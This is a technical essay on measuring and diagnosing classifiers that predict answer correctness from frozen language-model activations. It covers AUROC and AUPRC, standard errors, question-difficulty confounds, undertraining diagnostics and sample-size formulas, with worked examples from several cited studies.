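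Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) derive this identity in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* and report an extreme case of the effect. They had a Qwen2.5 model solve school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and an answer succeeded only if it was correct and appeared in a required box. One classifier, the format head, only detected the box. It reads text instead of activations, but the identity depends only on scores, so it still applies. Cieślak and Łubiński then trained the model (the "policy" of their title) on pairs of its own better and worse answers.

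| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in a box | 42% | 98% |
| Successful answers | 30% | 65% |
| Failures that do have a box | 16% | 96% |
| Format head's AUROC against failures without a box | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| Format head's AUROC against failures with a box | 0.507 | 0.489 |
| Format head's AUROC against all failures | 0.919 | 0.506 |

The head still detected its target error almost perfectly, but its overall AUROC fell to chance because the model had nearly stopped making that error. The identity reproduces the overall AUROC both before training (0.84 × 0.997 + 0.16 × 0.507 = 0.919) and after (0.04 × 0.995 + 0.96 × 0.489 = 0.509). The second result differs slightly from the measured 0.506 because Cieślak and Łubiński compute an AUROC for each problem and then average.

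They also replaced the head with a program that checks exactly whether an answer is boxed. The program's AUROC fell from 0.922 to about 0.519. It gives every boxed answer the same score, so wrong boxed answers tie with correct ones. AUROC counts each tie as half, so any format check would have shown a drop.

Choosing heads by this total can even favour the worse one. In a second task, engine design, Cieślak and Łubiński compared a learned head with an exact check of whether a design was feasible. The learned head was less accurate at detecting infeasible designs (0.966 against 1) but very slightly better than chance at detecting designs that failed for another reason. Those designs made up 97% of the failures, so the learned head got the higher total, 0.532 against 0.515.

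Unlike a format head, a correctness head is meant to catch every kind of error, so a score of 0.49 against boxed wrong answers would be a real defect. The identity still matters when comparing AUROCs from different test sets or different frozen models. A stronger model may have stopped making the easily detected errors, and then even a very well-trained head will score lower on the errors that remain. A lower AUROC on the stronger model therefore doesn't by itself show that the head needs more training.

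The overall AUROC may not narrow down how well a head detects one kind of error. In a single pool with the values from before training (an AUROC of 0.919, with 16% of failures boxed), the head's AUROC against unboxed failures must be at least 0.90. With the values from after training, it could be anything from 0 to 1. Reporting a separate AUROC for each kind of error solves this, but when one kind has become rare, many failures must be labelled to find enough examples of it. If only 4% of failures lack a box, labelling 100 random failures yields about four of them. Cieślak and Łubiński suggest deliberately adding such failures to the test set.

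### Why AUROC and AUPRC can disagree

The identity concerns the mix of errors, not the ratio of errors to correct answers. AUROC is insensitive to that ratio, so doubling the correct answers in a test set by adding more of the same kind doesn't change AUROC, apart from chance variation. But the ratio matters a great deal to a person who has to check the answers that a head flags.

Treat errors as the positive class, meaning the class the head is trying to find. Recall is the share of errors that the head flags, and precision is the share of flagged answers that really are errors. If a fraction e of all answers are errors, and the head flags a fraction r of the errors and a fraction f of the correct answers, then

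$$\text{precision} = \frac{e\,r}{e\,r + (1-e)\,f}.$$

A head that flags 80% of errors and 10% of correct answers has a precision of 0.95 if 70.6% of answers are errors, but only 0.69 if 21.9% are. Precision is lower in the second case because there are far more correct answers to flag by mistake. The head's recall and false-alarm rate are the same in both cases.

AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold varies, which is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. Unlike AUROC, it depends on the share of errors, e, as well as on the scores, as *Resolving power* and *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) point out. A head that scores at random has a precision of e at every threshold, so its AUPRC is about e, while its AUROC is 0.5 whatever e is.

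The results for BEATRICE, the detector that combines four kinds of internal signal, look contradictory unless you take this into account. Liu and colleagues report both measures, treating errors as the positive class.

| Test questions | Share of errors (chance AUPRC) | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in-domain, from memory | 0.706 | 0.839 | 0.913 |
| All in-domain, with passages | 0.219 | 0.932 | 0.826 |
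| HotpotQA, from memory | 0.622 | 0.844 | 0.866 |
| HotpotQA, with passages | 0.066 | 0.829 | 0.437 |

The detector has a higher AUROC when the model has supporting passages, but a higher AUPRC when the model answers from memory. The label balance, given in the paper's appendix, explains the difference. The model answers 29.4% of these questions correctly from memory, so a detector that flagged answers at random would reach an AUPRC of 0.706. With passages, the model is right 78.1% of the time (78.8% when a larger model has rewritten the passages), so random flagging would reach about 0.22.

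BEATRICE's AUPRC is about 70% of the way from chance to perfect when the model answers from memory, and about 78% when it has passages. This comparison adjusts only crudely for the share of errors, but like AUROC, it indicates that the detector separates right answers from wrong ones better when the model has passages.

The effect is easier to see on HotpotQA, one of the three in-domain datasets, because its AUROCs with and without passages are nearly equal. Its AUPRC is half as high with passages as without them, mostly because the model then gets only 33 of 500 questions wrong. That lower AUPRC, 0.437, is more than six times the chance level, although on its own it might suggest that the detector had learned little about this dataset.

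AUPRC also depends on which class counts as positive. If Liu and colleagues had treated correct answers as the positive class, the chance level for answers from memory would have been 0.294 instead of 0.706. AUROC would have been the same, because reversing both the labels and the scores leaves the same pairs correctly ranked. An AUPRC therefore means little unless it is reported with the positive class and its frequency.

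For a person who must read every flagged answer, AUPRC or the precision at the chosen threshold is still the more useful figure. To find out whether a head has extracted all it can from the activations, AUROC is the better guide, because it doesn't move merely because errors became rarer in the test set. (Rare errors in the training data are a separate problem, since they can make the head itself worse.)

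### How precise an AUROC is

A test set gives an estimate of a head's AUROC, and the estimate can be poor when there are few wrong answers, even if there are many pairs of one wrong and one correct answer. A test set with 50 wrong answers and 950 correct ones contains 47,500 such pairs, but they are far from independent, because an odd score for one wrong answer affects all 950 pairs that include it.

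Hanley and McNeil give a standard error that allows for this. With A for the AUROC, n₁ errors and n₀ correct answers,

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_1 - 1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n_0 - 1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{n_1 n_0}}.$$

Here Q₁ is the probability that two randomly chosen errors both look more suspicious to the head than one randomly chosen correct answer. Q₂ is the probability that one error looks more suspicious than two correct answers. Both can be counted from the scores, but a common shortcut, which assumes that the scores follow exponential distributions, needs only A:

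$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2 - A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1 + A}.$$

For an AUROC of 0.80, Q₁ is 0.667 and Q₂ is 0.711, while A² is 0.64. With 50 errors among 1,000 answers,

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.16 + 49 \times 0.0267 + 949 \times 0.0711}{50 \times 950}} \approx 0.038.$$

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it runs from roughly 0.73 to 0.87. With 500 errors among 10,000 answers, the standard error falls to 0.012 and the interval narrows to 0.78–0.82.

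Nearly all of the 0.038 comes from the last term in the numerator, which contributes about 0.0711 divided by the number of errors to the squared standard error. Adding correct answers therefore hardly reduces the standard error. With 50 errors among 10,000 answers, it is still 0.038 to three decimal places, but with 500 errors among 1,000 answers, it falls to 0.014.

The shortcut is approximate. If the scores instead follow two bell curves of equal width, 50 errors among 1,000 answers give a standard error of about 0.032. The shortcut also treats the two classes differently, so swapping them gives 0.025. These standard errors are all large compared with the 0.01 or 0.02 that often separates two published heads, or that a developer might hope to gain from more training data.

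Comparing two heads on the same answers is more precise than these figures suggest. An unusually hard answer tends to lower both AUROCs, so part of the error cancels in the difference. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) accounts for this using the correlation between the two areas. If each head's AUROC has a standard error of 0.038, the standard error of the difference is 0.054 when the two estimates are uncorrelated, but 0.024 when their correlation is 0.8.

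Liu and colleagues used a more direct method, the paired bootstrap. They drew 10,000 new test sets at random from the original one, with repeats allowed, and recomputed the difference between two detectors each time. On PopQA, from memory, BEATRICE's lead of 0.018 over the best sampling method was not statistically significant with 1,000 questions. Its similarly small lead over the hidden-state encoder on Natural Questions was significant. The second comparison had more questions, more evenly balanced labels, and two closely related detectors that probably make many of the same mistakes.

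### Ranking questions and ranking answers

In a test set with many questions, almost every pair consists of a correct answer to one question and an incorrect answer to another. A head can order these pairs correctly just by recognising which question is harder.

Suppose a model answers two questions four times each, getting the easy one right three times and the hard one right once. A head whose only input is the question scores every answer to the easy question 0.75 and every answer to the hard one 0.25. Pairing each of the four correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives 16 pairs. In nine pairs, the correct answer is to the easy question and the incorrect answer is to the hard one, so the correct answer scores higher. In one pair the reverse is true, and the incorrect answer scores higher. The other six pairs are ties because both answers are to the same question. AUROC counts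 a tie as half, so it is (9 + 3)/16 = 0.75, even though the head cannot distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

Whether relying on question difficulty is a fault depends on the use. Difficulty is a legitimate clue for deciding when a system should look something up, since the goal is to identify questions the model is likely to get wrong. But it doesn't help a system choose the best of several answers to one question. The relevant figure for that use is the within-question AUROC, which compares only answers to the same question.

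Pooling several datasets can have a similar effect on a larger scale. The in-domain test set for BEATRICE takes 500 questions from each of three datasets. With the original passages, the model answers 93.4% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, 89.4% of those from 2WikiMultihopQA and 51.4% of those from MuSiQue. These rates imply that a head that recognised only the dataset would reach an AUROC of 0.77. When the model answers from memory, the rates are closer together, and such a head would reach 0.63. BEATRICE does much better than this, with 0.829 on HotpotQA alone, 0.954 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 0.874 on MuSiQue, but its pooled figure of 0.932 is still higher than its figures for HotpotQA and MuSiQue.

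*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) tested both kinds of ranking on one frozen model, Ouro-RLTT, which has 2.6 billion weights. A looped model runs the same layers several times for each token, and Ouro-RLTT runs its 48 layers four times. Each question in the synthetic logic task lists some facts and rules and asks whether a statement is true, false or unknown. The model answered each question four times. A linear head then read activations from three layers on all four loops, averaged over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning.

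Kirin kept only answers that stated no conclusion within those 48 tokens, and fixed the rule for detecting a conclusion before generating any data. That left 412 test answers, 45 of them incorrect, from 165 questions. The head reached an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for a baseline that used the probabilities of the 48 tokens. The activations therefore added an estimated 0.243, with a 95% interval from 0.129 to 0.365, or about half to one and a half times the estimate.

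A wide interval is expected with so few errors. Hanley and McNeil's approximation gives a standard error of 0.043 for the AUROC of 0.758 alone, assuming all 412 answers are independent. Answers to the same question are not independent, so Kirin calculated the interval by resampling whole questions instead of single answers.

The interval excludes zero comfortably, but it doesn't show where the gain comes from. The baseline had no information about difficulty. Kirin found that the number of proof steps and the prompt length gave an AUROC of 0.686 on the same answers, and then ran a second test on 1,164 new questions, all from the two hardest levels. The activations added 0.153 over token probabilities alone, but 0.053 (interval −0.006 to 0.109) over a baseline that also had six facts about the question. One of those facts was which option is correct, which a deployed system wouldn't have,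 so the second baseline is stronger than any a developer could use on new questions. Even so, much of what the head predicts across questions can be predicted from features of the question.

Question difficulty cannot help the head rank two answers to the same question. The second test set contained 73 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, and the head gave the correct answer the higher score in 74% of them (interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for token probabilities and the question facts together. So the head does detect something about the individual answer. These pairs barely affect the pooled AUROC, however, because they are less than 0.2% of the 39,884 pairs formed by the test set's 59 incorrect and 676 correct answers.

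What the head detects may be fairly specific to this task. In most of the 237 such pairs in the full second set, the incorrect answer reached its conclusion sooner. The head ranked 76% of those pairs correctly but only 52% of the rest, so it seems to detect when the model is about to conclude early. A simple classifier that counted words in the same 48 tokens did as well as the head within questions (75% of the 73 pairs), so the activations weren't necessary.

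On GSM8K, the head ranked 53% of pairs from the same problem correctly, with an interval from 45% to 61%, so it is unclear whether the head does better than chance. The model again made too few errors for a precise estimate. It solves about 95% of these problems, and only 93 of the 2,000 that Kirin used had both a correct and an incorrect answer to compare.

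## What it means for a head to be undertrained

A head with an AUROC of 0.74 is 0.26 below the 1.0 of a perfect ranking. More training data might close much of that gap or none of it, depending on its cause.

### Four parts of the shortfall

Hold fixed the frozen model, the stored activations and the source of the test questions. Let A be the AUROC of the head that the developer actually trained, and compare it with three others:

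- Aₙ is the AUROC of the same kind of head, trained on the same n examples with the best training settings.
- A∞ is the AUROC of the same kind of head, trained equally well on unlimited, correctly labelled examples. This is the ceiling.
- A* is the AUROC of the best possible head of any kind on these activations.

The distance from A to 1 then splits into four parts:

$$1 - A = \underbrace{(1 - A^{*})}_{\text{missing information}} + \underbrace{(A^{*} - A_\infty)}_{\text{head limit}} + \underbrace{(A_\infty - A_n)}_{\text{example shortage}} + \underbrace{(A_n - A)}_{\text{optimisation shortfall}}$$

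Suppose A is 0.74, Aₙ is 0.76, A∞ is 0.82 and A* is 0.88. Missing information then accounts for 0.12 of the shortfall, the head limit for 0.06, the example shortage for 0.06 and the optimisation shortfall for 0.02. Only the last two are undertraining, so this head is undertrained by 0.08. Perfect training and unlimited examples would bring it to at most 0.82.

Some missing information is unavoidable. If a model samples its answers and gets a question right three times in four, no activation stored before the answer can show which attempts will fail. Wrong test labels also limit the score a head can reach. If 2% of the labels in a balanced test set are wrong at random, even a perfect head gets an AUROC of only 0.98.

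Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, made a similar split for linear heads on 169 frozen vision models, but they divided classification error instead of AUROC and had no term for unfinished optimisation. In the best recent models, the largest part of the error came from training the head on a limited number of examples, even though the heads had the whole training set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A shortage of examples can therefore be the main source of error even with a large training set, though sorting photographs into many classes may need more examples than separating right answers from wrong ones.

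A developer can measure A directly but has to infer the other three quantities from experiments.

### Learning curves and training scores

The most direct test of whether a head had too few training examples is a learning curve. The developer keeps the test set fixed, draws random subsets of, say, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 training questions, and trains a new head on each. Every size needs several subsets, perhaps ten, because a head trained on a lucky draw of 500 can beat one trained on an unlucky draw of 1,000. If the model answered each question more than once, each subset should include either all the answers to a question or none of them.

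The developer should also choose the training settings again at each size. A penalty that suits 4,000 examples may be too weak for 500, and the curve would then reflect poor settings as well as too few examples. If AUROC is still rising at the largest size, the head needs more examples. If the last doubling adds less than the usual difference between subsets, more examples of the same kind will probably add little. Published curves vary, but one head in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) lost at most 0.05 on two question sets when trained on only 20% of its data.

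A variation checks whether the head has too few examples of the rarer label. The developer adds only incorrect answers to the training set, then returns to the original set and adds the same number of correct answers instead. If only the incorrect answers help, the head needs more of them, and labelling more answers at random would be a slow way to collect them.

Comparing training AUROC with test AUROC gives a rough estimate of a head's ceiling without extra labels. A well-fitted head usually scores above its ceiling on its training examples and below it on new ones, so the ceiling should lie between the two scores. The estimate is rough because strong regularization or early stopping can keep the training score below the ceiling.

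The comparison is most useful when the two scores are close. They were less than 0.04 apart for Salehmohamed and colleagues' hierarchical transformer, so more data of the same kind would probably add no more than that. The gap was about 0.2 for their pooled network, where more data might add as much as 0.2 or nothing, and the two scores alone aren't enough to tell how much.

### Steps, learning rates and penalties

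Insufficient optimisation is the easiest fault to test for. The developer retrains the head on the same stored activations for more steps, trying several learning rates and penalty strengths, then selects the best retrained head on validation data and compares it with the original on the test set.

Comparing runs from different starting weights can also reveal undertraining in logistic regression with an L2 penalty. The loss has a single minimum, so all completed runs on the same data give the same head. If two runs rank the answers differently, at least one stopped too soon. This check doesn't work for a network with a middle layer, because its training can settle on many different sets of weights.

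Training can look finished when it isn't. Under a squared-error loss, gradient descent learns each main direction of variation in the activations separately. After t steps with learning rate η, it has learned a fraction

$$1 - (1 - \eta\lambda)^t$$

of the weight it should give a direction, where λ is proportional to the variance of the activations in that direction. If ηλ is 0.1, then 50 steps learn 99.5% of the weight. For a direction with a hundredth of that variance, ηλ is 0.001, and 50 steps learn 4.9%. Reaching 99% would take about 4,600 steps. Logistic regression doesn't follow this formula exactly, but it too is slow in directions of low variance. If correctness shows up mainly in such a direction, the loss may hardly move for a long time before the head improves. Rescaling every activation number to the same variance reduces the problem.

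The difference-of-means head gives a useful reference point. Start logistic regression with all its weights at zero and its offset set to predict ȳ, the overall share of correct answers. The first step of gradient descent then moves the weights in the direction

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (y_i - \bar{y})\, h_i = \bar{y}(1-\bar{y})(\mu_1 - \mu_0),$$

which is the direction of the difference-of-means head. A very strong L2 penalty gives nearly the same direction, because it keeps the weights close to zero. Logistic regression that stops too soon or has too strong a penalty therefore behaves much like the simpler head.

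If logistic regression ranks new answers worse than the difference-of-means head does on the same data, it has probably overfitted and needs a stronger penalty or fewer training steps. Overfitting also puts A below Aₙ, but it is the opposite of undertraining. The gap between Aₙ and A counts as undertraining only when more or better optimisation closes it.

Early stopping can cause either fault. On a small validation set, a score that is high by chance can go unbeaten for several epochs, which ends training while the head is still improving. Training the head once for the maximum number of epochs, with a larger validation set, would show whether it had stopped too soon.

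### Larger heads

To test whether the head is the limiting factor, the developer trains a more flexible head on the same activations, with enough regularisation to prevent memorisation. If the more flexible head ranks new answers better, the simpler one was failing to use some of the information in the activations. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues for complex heads because a weak head can make information that is present look absent.

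A larger head is often little more accurate than a smaller one. *Pareto Probing* (2020) trained 50 networks, with zero to five hidden layers, for each combination of language, model and grammar task. On simple tasks, the linear heads were almost as accurate as the networks.

A larger head may fail to outperform a smaller one because there is nothing more to find, or because it could do better but has too few training examples. The size tests for Gnosis don't settle which explanation is right. Ghasemabadi and Niu found no gain from widening the hidden-state branch. Doubling the number of positions it keeps from 192 to 384 left AUROC at 0.92, and adding two layers raised it to 0.93. A bigger branch therefore offers little benefit on their training set, but a wider one might still outperform the narrower one with several times as many answers. Repeating the comparison on half the data would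 help. If halving the data hurts the wide branch much more than the narrow one, the wide branch probably has too few examples.

### Shuffled labels

Another control is to retrain the head on shuffled correctness labels, as Azaria and Mitchell did. Any success on these labels is memorisation. A linear head on activations of 4,096 numbers can perfectly separate any labelling of up to 4,097 examples, unless the points are arranged in some special way. It can separate about half of all possible labellings of 8,194 examples. A training AUROC of 1.0 on 2,000 examples is therefore no evidence that the activations contain information about correctness.

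Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a version of this control for heads that classify words. Each distinct word gets a fixed random label, and the head's "selectivity" is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. This works because common words recur in the test set, where a head can use the labels it memorised in training. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) points out that the control is of little use when no training word recurs. This usually applies to correctness heads, because each question appears only once. A head trained on shuffled labels will get a test AUROC of about 0.5 whatever its size, so subtracting the control score adds no information.

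Shuffling labels within groups is more informative. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained heads to predict whether an intervention using a hidden state would succeed. Success depended partly on the state's position in the reasoning, so the control shuffled labels only among states at the same position. A head trained on the shuffled labels could learn only the success rate of each position. Similarly, if a correctness head is trained on several pooled datasets, one could shuffle labels within each dataset. The control's AUROC would then measure how well a head can predict correctness by recognising the dataset alone.

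Shuffling can also be combined with the test of larger heads. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studied models that control robots, trained heads of increasing width on both real and shuffled labels and tested whether extra width helped significantly more on the real ones. For a fair comparison, the real-label and shuffled-label heads need the same amount of training and the same activations. *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* (2023) stopped its control after the same number of updates as the real head. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when a randomly initialised model replaced the trained one, so this accuracy depends on the activations as well as on the head.

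### Which results suggest which cause

No single test is enough to identify the cause, but some combinations of tests narrow it down well. The table assumes that the test and training questions come from the same source. If a head does well on these test questions but badly on questions from elsewhere, the cause is a change in the test distribution, which is a separate problem.

| Results | Most likely cause |
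|---|---|
| AUROC still rises at the largest training size, and training AUROC is well above test AUROC | Example shortage |
| Adding incorrect answers raises AUROC, but adding as many correct ones doesn't | Shortage of the minority class |
| More steps or another learning rate raises both training and test AUROC on the same data | Optimisation shortfall |
| A stronger penalty or fewer steps raises test AUROC and lowers training AUROC | Overfitting that better settings can reduce |
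| The curve is flat, training and test AUROC are close, and a larger head does better | Head limit |
| The curve is flat for small and large heads alike, and no change of settings helps | Missing information or wrong test labels |
| Training AUROC is as high with shuffled labels as with real ones | Undecided, because the head can memorise its training set; a learning curve is needed |

One can diagnose missing information only by ruling out other causes. The diagnosis also applies only to the activations tested, since another layer or token may contain the information.

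### Perfect on the training set, poor on the test set

By the definition above, a head can be both overfitted and undertrained. A linear head trained on 2,000 examples might have an AUROC of 1.0 on those examples and 0.65 on new ones, and most practitioners would call it overfitted. If training on 20,000 examples would raise its AUROC on new ones to 0.80, it is also undertrained, with an example shortage of at least 0.15. If that AUROC would stay at 0.65, the head isn't undertrained and has only memorised noise on top of a weak signal. Its training AUROC would be 1.0 either way, so only a learning curve can distinguish the two cases.

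More training steps wouldn't help this head, but a stronger penalty might. If a stronger penalty raised AUROC to 0.72 on the same 2,000 examples, poor settings would account for 0.07 of the shortfall.

### A large head that loses on 500 examples and wins on 50,000

Suppose a linear head scores 0.78 after training on 500 examples and 0.81 after 50,000, while a large network scores 0.72 and then 0.87. With 500 examples, the linear head is the better choice and is hardly undertrained, since it is already near its ceiling. The network is badly undertrained, because it is at least 0.15 below its own ceiling. Someone who compared the two only at 500 examples might conclude that correctness is linearly encoded, when the network had too little training data to outperform the linear head.

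This also means that a larger head can reduce the head limit while increasing the example shortage. Dubois and colleagues similarly found that which of two vision models, SwAV or MSN, did better depended on the number of labels. With all of ImageNet's labels, a linear head on SwAV was correct on 76% of images, and a head on MSN was correct on 74%. With three labelled images per class, the SwAV head got 37% and the MSN head 63%.

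### A baseline with less tuning

Authors usually tune their own method carefully and may run the older one with default settings. Suppose AUROC varies between reasonable settings with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best of 50 settings will then beat the average one by about 0.022, which is as large as the gap between many published heads. If the variation comes from real differences between settings and not from noise in the validation set, testing on a clean test set doesn't remove this advantage.

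The comparison between Gnosis and its final-token baseline is harder to judge, because the gap is much larger and the baseline reads only one token. Ghasemabadi and Niu ran this baseline on only one of their five models, and their paper doesn't give its learning rate, number of training steps or penalty. Tuning would have to be very poor to explain the gap by itself. They would need to search over the same settings for the baseline as for their own head to find out how much tuning contributed.

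A baseline can also be weak because it lacks useful inputs, which more training can't make up for. When Kirin added the number of proof steps and the prompt length to the inputs of his token-probability baseline, the gain from activations on his first set of logic questions fell from 0.243 to 0.073 (interval −0.014 to 0.162).

### HARISSA and the limit set by freezing

All these tests take the activations as given, but a developer can also change them by altering the model. In *HARISSA*, Alkiek, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen 3.5 4B. They had the frozen model answer the training questions and graded the answers. They then fine-tuned the model to predict those grades from two activations, one at the end of the prompt and one at the end of the answer. The fine-tuning used low-rank adapters, which are small trainable matrices added to the existing ones. It changed the accuracy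 of the model's answers by at most 1.7 percentage points.

Afterwards they discarded the heads used in fine-tuning and fitted new logistic regressions to the fine-tuned model's activations. For comparison, they fitted the same kind of head to the frozen model's activations. Two medical sets, MedQA and MedMCQA, had 10,178 training questions each, and BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, had 2,188. The table shows AUROC for the heads at the end of the answer, with the model's thinking mode off and on.

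| Questions | Thinking mode | Frozen activations | Fine-tuned activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | off | 0.716 | 0.840 |
| MedQA | on | 0.812 | 0.818 |
| MedMCQA | off | 0.680 | 0.759 |
| MedMCQA | on | 0.716 | 0.746 |
| BBH | off | 0.752 | 0.914 |
| BBH | on | 0.852 | 0.928 |

With thinking off, fine-tuning added between 0.08 and 0.16. With thinking on, it added between 0.01 and 0.08. The heads at the end of the prompt gained less than 0.05 everywhere. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the standard error of the first one is only about 0.02, so chance can't explain the largest gains. (The paper's text gives average gains of 0.12 on MedQA and 0.09 on BBH, but the figures in the table average 0.065 and 0.12.)

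So this model, with these labels and a linear head, can score higher than 0.716 on MedQA. But the result doesn't show that the frozen head has reached its ceiling. The frozen activations may lack the information, or contain it in a form that a linear head can't use. Or the signal may be there but too faint to find with 10,178 examples. A learning curve on the frozen activations, or a larger head trained on them, would have helped separate these explanations, but Alkiek and colleagues report neither. Fine-tuning also changes how the model combines information from earlier tokens and layers, so the comparison is partly between a small head and a much larger one.

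Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues found a similar limit in an older study, *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024). They used about 20,000 graded answers to train a small network on frozen last-layer activations, as well as versions that also adjusted the model with adapters. The frozen head beat the untrained baselines on multiple-choice questions, but when the model had to write its own answers to the same kind of question, good performance required adjusting the model. They conclude that frozen activations are typically insufficient for estimates that generalise well, though they tested only one kind of frozen head, which read a single layer.

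### Gaokerena: a diagnosis the evidence can't settle

Ghassabi, Baradaran Kashani and colleagues (2026), in *Gaokerena*, trained heads for two Persian medical models with 8 billion parameters each, one adapted to medical knowledge and the other to medical reasoning. The heads judge individual claims rather than whole answers, using attention maps and the probabilities of the four most likely tokens at each position. Another language model labelled each claim as supported or hallucinated. For each medical model, the study used 1,458 responses for training, 92 for choosing the best epoch and 50 for testing. The heads reached AUROCs of 0.785 and 0.781.

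All four parts of the shortfall could be large here. The heads may be missing information because they don't receive the hidden states, which were the strongest signal in BEATRICE. No other kind of head was tested on these inputs, so the head limit is unknown. The training responses for the first model contain about 55,000 claims, but the effective number of examples is much smaller because a typical response supplies nearly 40 claims, all on one question.

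It is also unclear whether the heads were fully optimised. The first head's validation score peaked at epoch 3, after about 550 updates, and training stopped at epoch 6. Ghassabi and colleagues say this quick convergence is consistent with the head being small relative to the language model. But a two-layer transformer of this width usually has more than 10 million weights, which is a lot for 1,458 responses, so the head may have started to overfit by epoch 3. The peak could also have been due to chance, since there were only 92 validation responses. Both heads swung between high precision and high recall from one epoch to the next, but a shift in all the scores can cause such swings without changing how the responses are ranked.

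Ghassabi and colleagues take the nearly equal AUROCs to mean that the signal is equally learnable from both models. But the AUROCs would also be nearly equal if both heads were equally short of training examples, since the heads had the same questions, the same number of training responses and the same settings.

The test set is also too small to detect modest improvements. If all 1,951 test claims for the first model were independent, Hanley and McNeil's formula would give a standard error of 0.014. With about 39 claims per response and a correlation of 0.1 between claims in the same response, the effective number of claims falls by a factor of

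$$1 + (39 - 1) \times 0.1 = 4.8,$$

and the standard error rises to about 0.03. Doubling the training data could raise AUROC by several hundredths without a clear change on this test set.

The paper reports no learning curve or training AUROC, but Ghassabi and colleagues could produce both from the labels they already have. They could train heads on a quarter, a half and all of the training responses, and use cross-validation to test on each of the 1,600 responses once. With 32 times as many test responses, the standard error would fall to between 0.005 and 0.006.

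## How the number of training examples limits a head

For the difference-of-means head, a simple model of the activations gives a formula for the effect of having too few training examples. The simplest version greatly overstates this effect in real heads. A corrected version explains why one head may need a few hundred examples while another with the same number of inputs may need tens of thousands.

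### A formula for the difference-of-means head

Suppose an activation has d numbers, each varying independently around its mean in a bell curve with variance 1. The vector of means is μ₁ for correct answers and μ₀ for incorrect ones. Let δ = μ₁ − μ₀ be the true difference between the means, and D its length. A head that used δ as its weights would have an AUROC of Φ(D/√2), as with the two bell curves of scores. Under these assumptions, no other kind of head could do better.

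The developer doesn't know the true means and has to estimate them from n₁ correct and n₂ incorrect examples. Averaging n₁ examples leaves a random error of variance 1/n₁ in each of the d numbers, and the other average has an error of variance 1/n₂. The head therefore uses the direction

$$\hat{w} = \delta + e,$$

where each entry of the error vector e has variance 1/n₁ + 1/n₂. Along this direction, the centres of the two groups of scores are $\hat{w}^{\top}\delta / \lVert \hat{w} \rVert$ standard deviations apart, so

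$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\hat{w}^{\top}\delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\lVert \hat{w} \rVert}\right).$$

Over many random draws of training examples, $\hat{w}^{\top}\delta$ averages D², and $\lVert \hat{w} \rVert^2$ averages D² + d(1/n₁ + 1/n₂). Substituting these averages gives

$$\text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{D^2}{\sqrt{2\left(D^2 + d\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}\right)\right)}}\right).$$

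The D² in the numerator is the signal. It doesn't depend on the number of examples, because the errors push the estimate towards δ as often as away from it. The D² in the denominator is the squared length of the true direction. With unlimited examples, only this D² and the factor of 2 remain in the denominator, so the formula reduces to Φ(D/√2).

The remaining term, d(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), is the squared length of the error, which we call the noise term. Every dimension adds to it equally, including those that contain no information about correctness. The rarer label contributes more to it than the common one. When the classes are the same size, the noise term is 4d/n, where n is the total number of examples.

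### 4,096 dimensions and a ceiling of 0.85

Llama 3.1 8B has activations of 4,096 numbers. Suppose the ceiling is 0.85. Since Φ(1.036) = 0.85, D is 1.036 × √2 = 1.47, and D² is about 2.15. With 500 correct and 500 incorrect examples, the noise term is 4 × 4,096 / 1,000 = 16.4, and

$$\text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{2.15}{\sqrt{2(2.15 + 16.4)}}\right) = \Phi(0.35) = 0.64.$$

The same calculation for larger training sets gives the other rows of this table.

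| Examples | Noise term | Angle between learned and true direction | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16.4 | 70° | 0.64 |
| 10,000 | 1.64 | 41° | 0.78 |
| 100,000 | 0.16 | 15° | 0.84 |

The AUROC is 0.64 because thousands of small errors, one per dimension, add up to a vector nearly three times as long as the true difference. An unlucky sample would not explain it, since AUROC would have a standard deviation of only about 0.006 across random draws of 1,000 examples.

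With few examples, the noise term is much larger than D², and the AUROC's excess over 0.5 grows roughly with the square root of n, so quadrupling the number of examples about doubles that excess. With many examples, the gap between the AUROC and its ceiling is roughly proportional to 1/n, so doubling the number of examples roughly halves the gap.

In that second regime, near the ceiling, a rule of thumb for learning curves is that the AUROC still to be gained is about as large as the gain from the last doubling of the training set. Here, going from 50,000 to 100,000 examples adds 0.008 and leaves 0.009 to gain.

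The formula also shows that a head needs more examples to learn a weaker signal. The next table gives the number of examples per dimension that a head needs to come within 0.01 of its ceiling when the two classes are the same size.

| Ceiling | Examples per dimension |
|---|---|
| 0.65 | 87 |
| 0.75 | 44 |
| 0.85 | 22 |
| 0.95 | 6 |

With 4,096 equal dimensions, that comes to about 89,000 examples if the ceiling is 0.85 and about 356,000 if it is 0.65. So a low AUROC is no reason to assume that a head has reached its ceiling.

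Wrong training labels have the same effect as a smaller training set. If a random 10% of labels in each class are wrong, the two averages move towards each other, and the difference between them shrinks to 80% of its true length. The noise stays the same, so the developer needs about 1.6 times as many examples (1/0.8²) to reach the same AUROC. The ceiling doesn't change, because the difference still points in the same direction.

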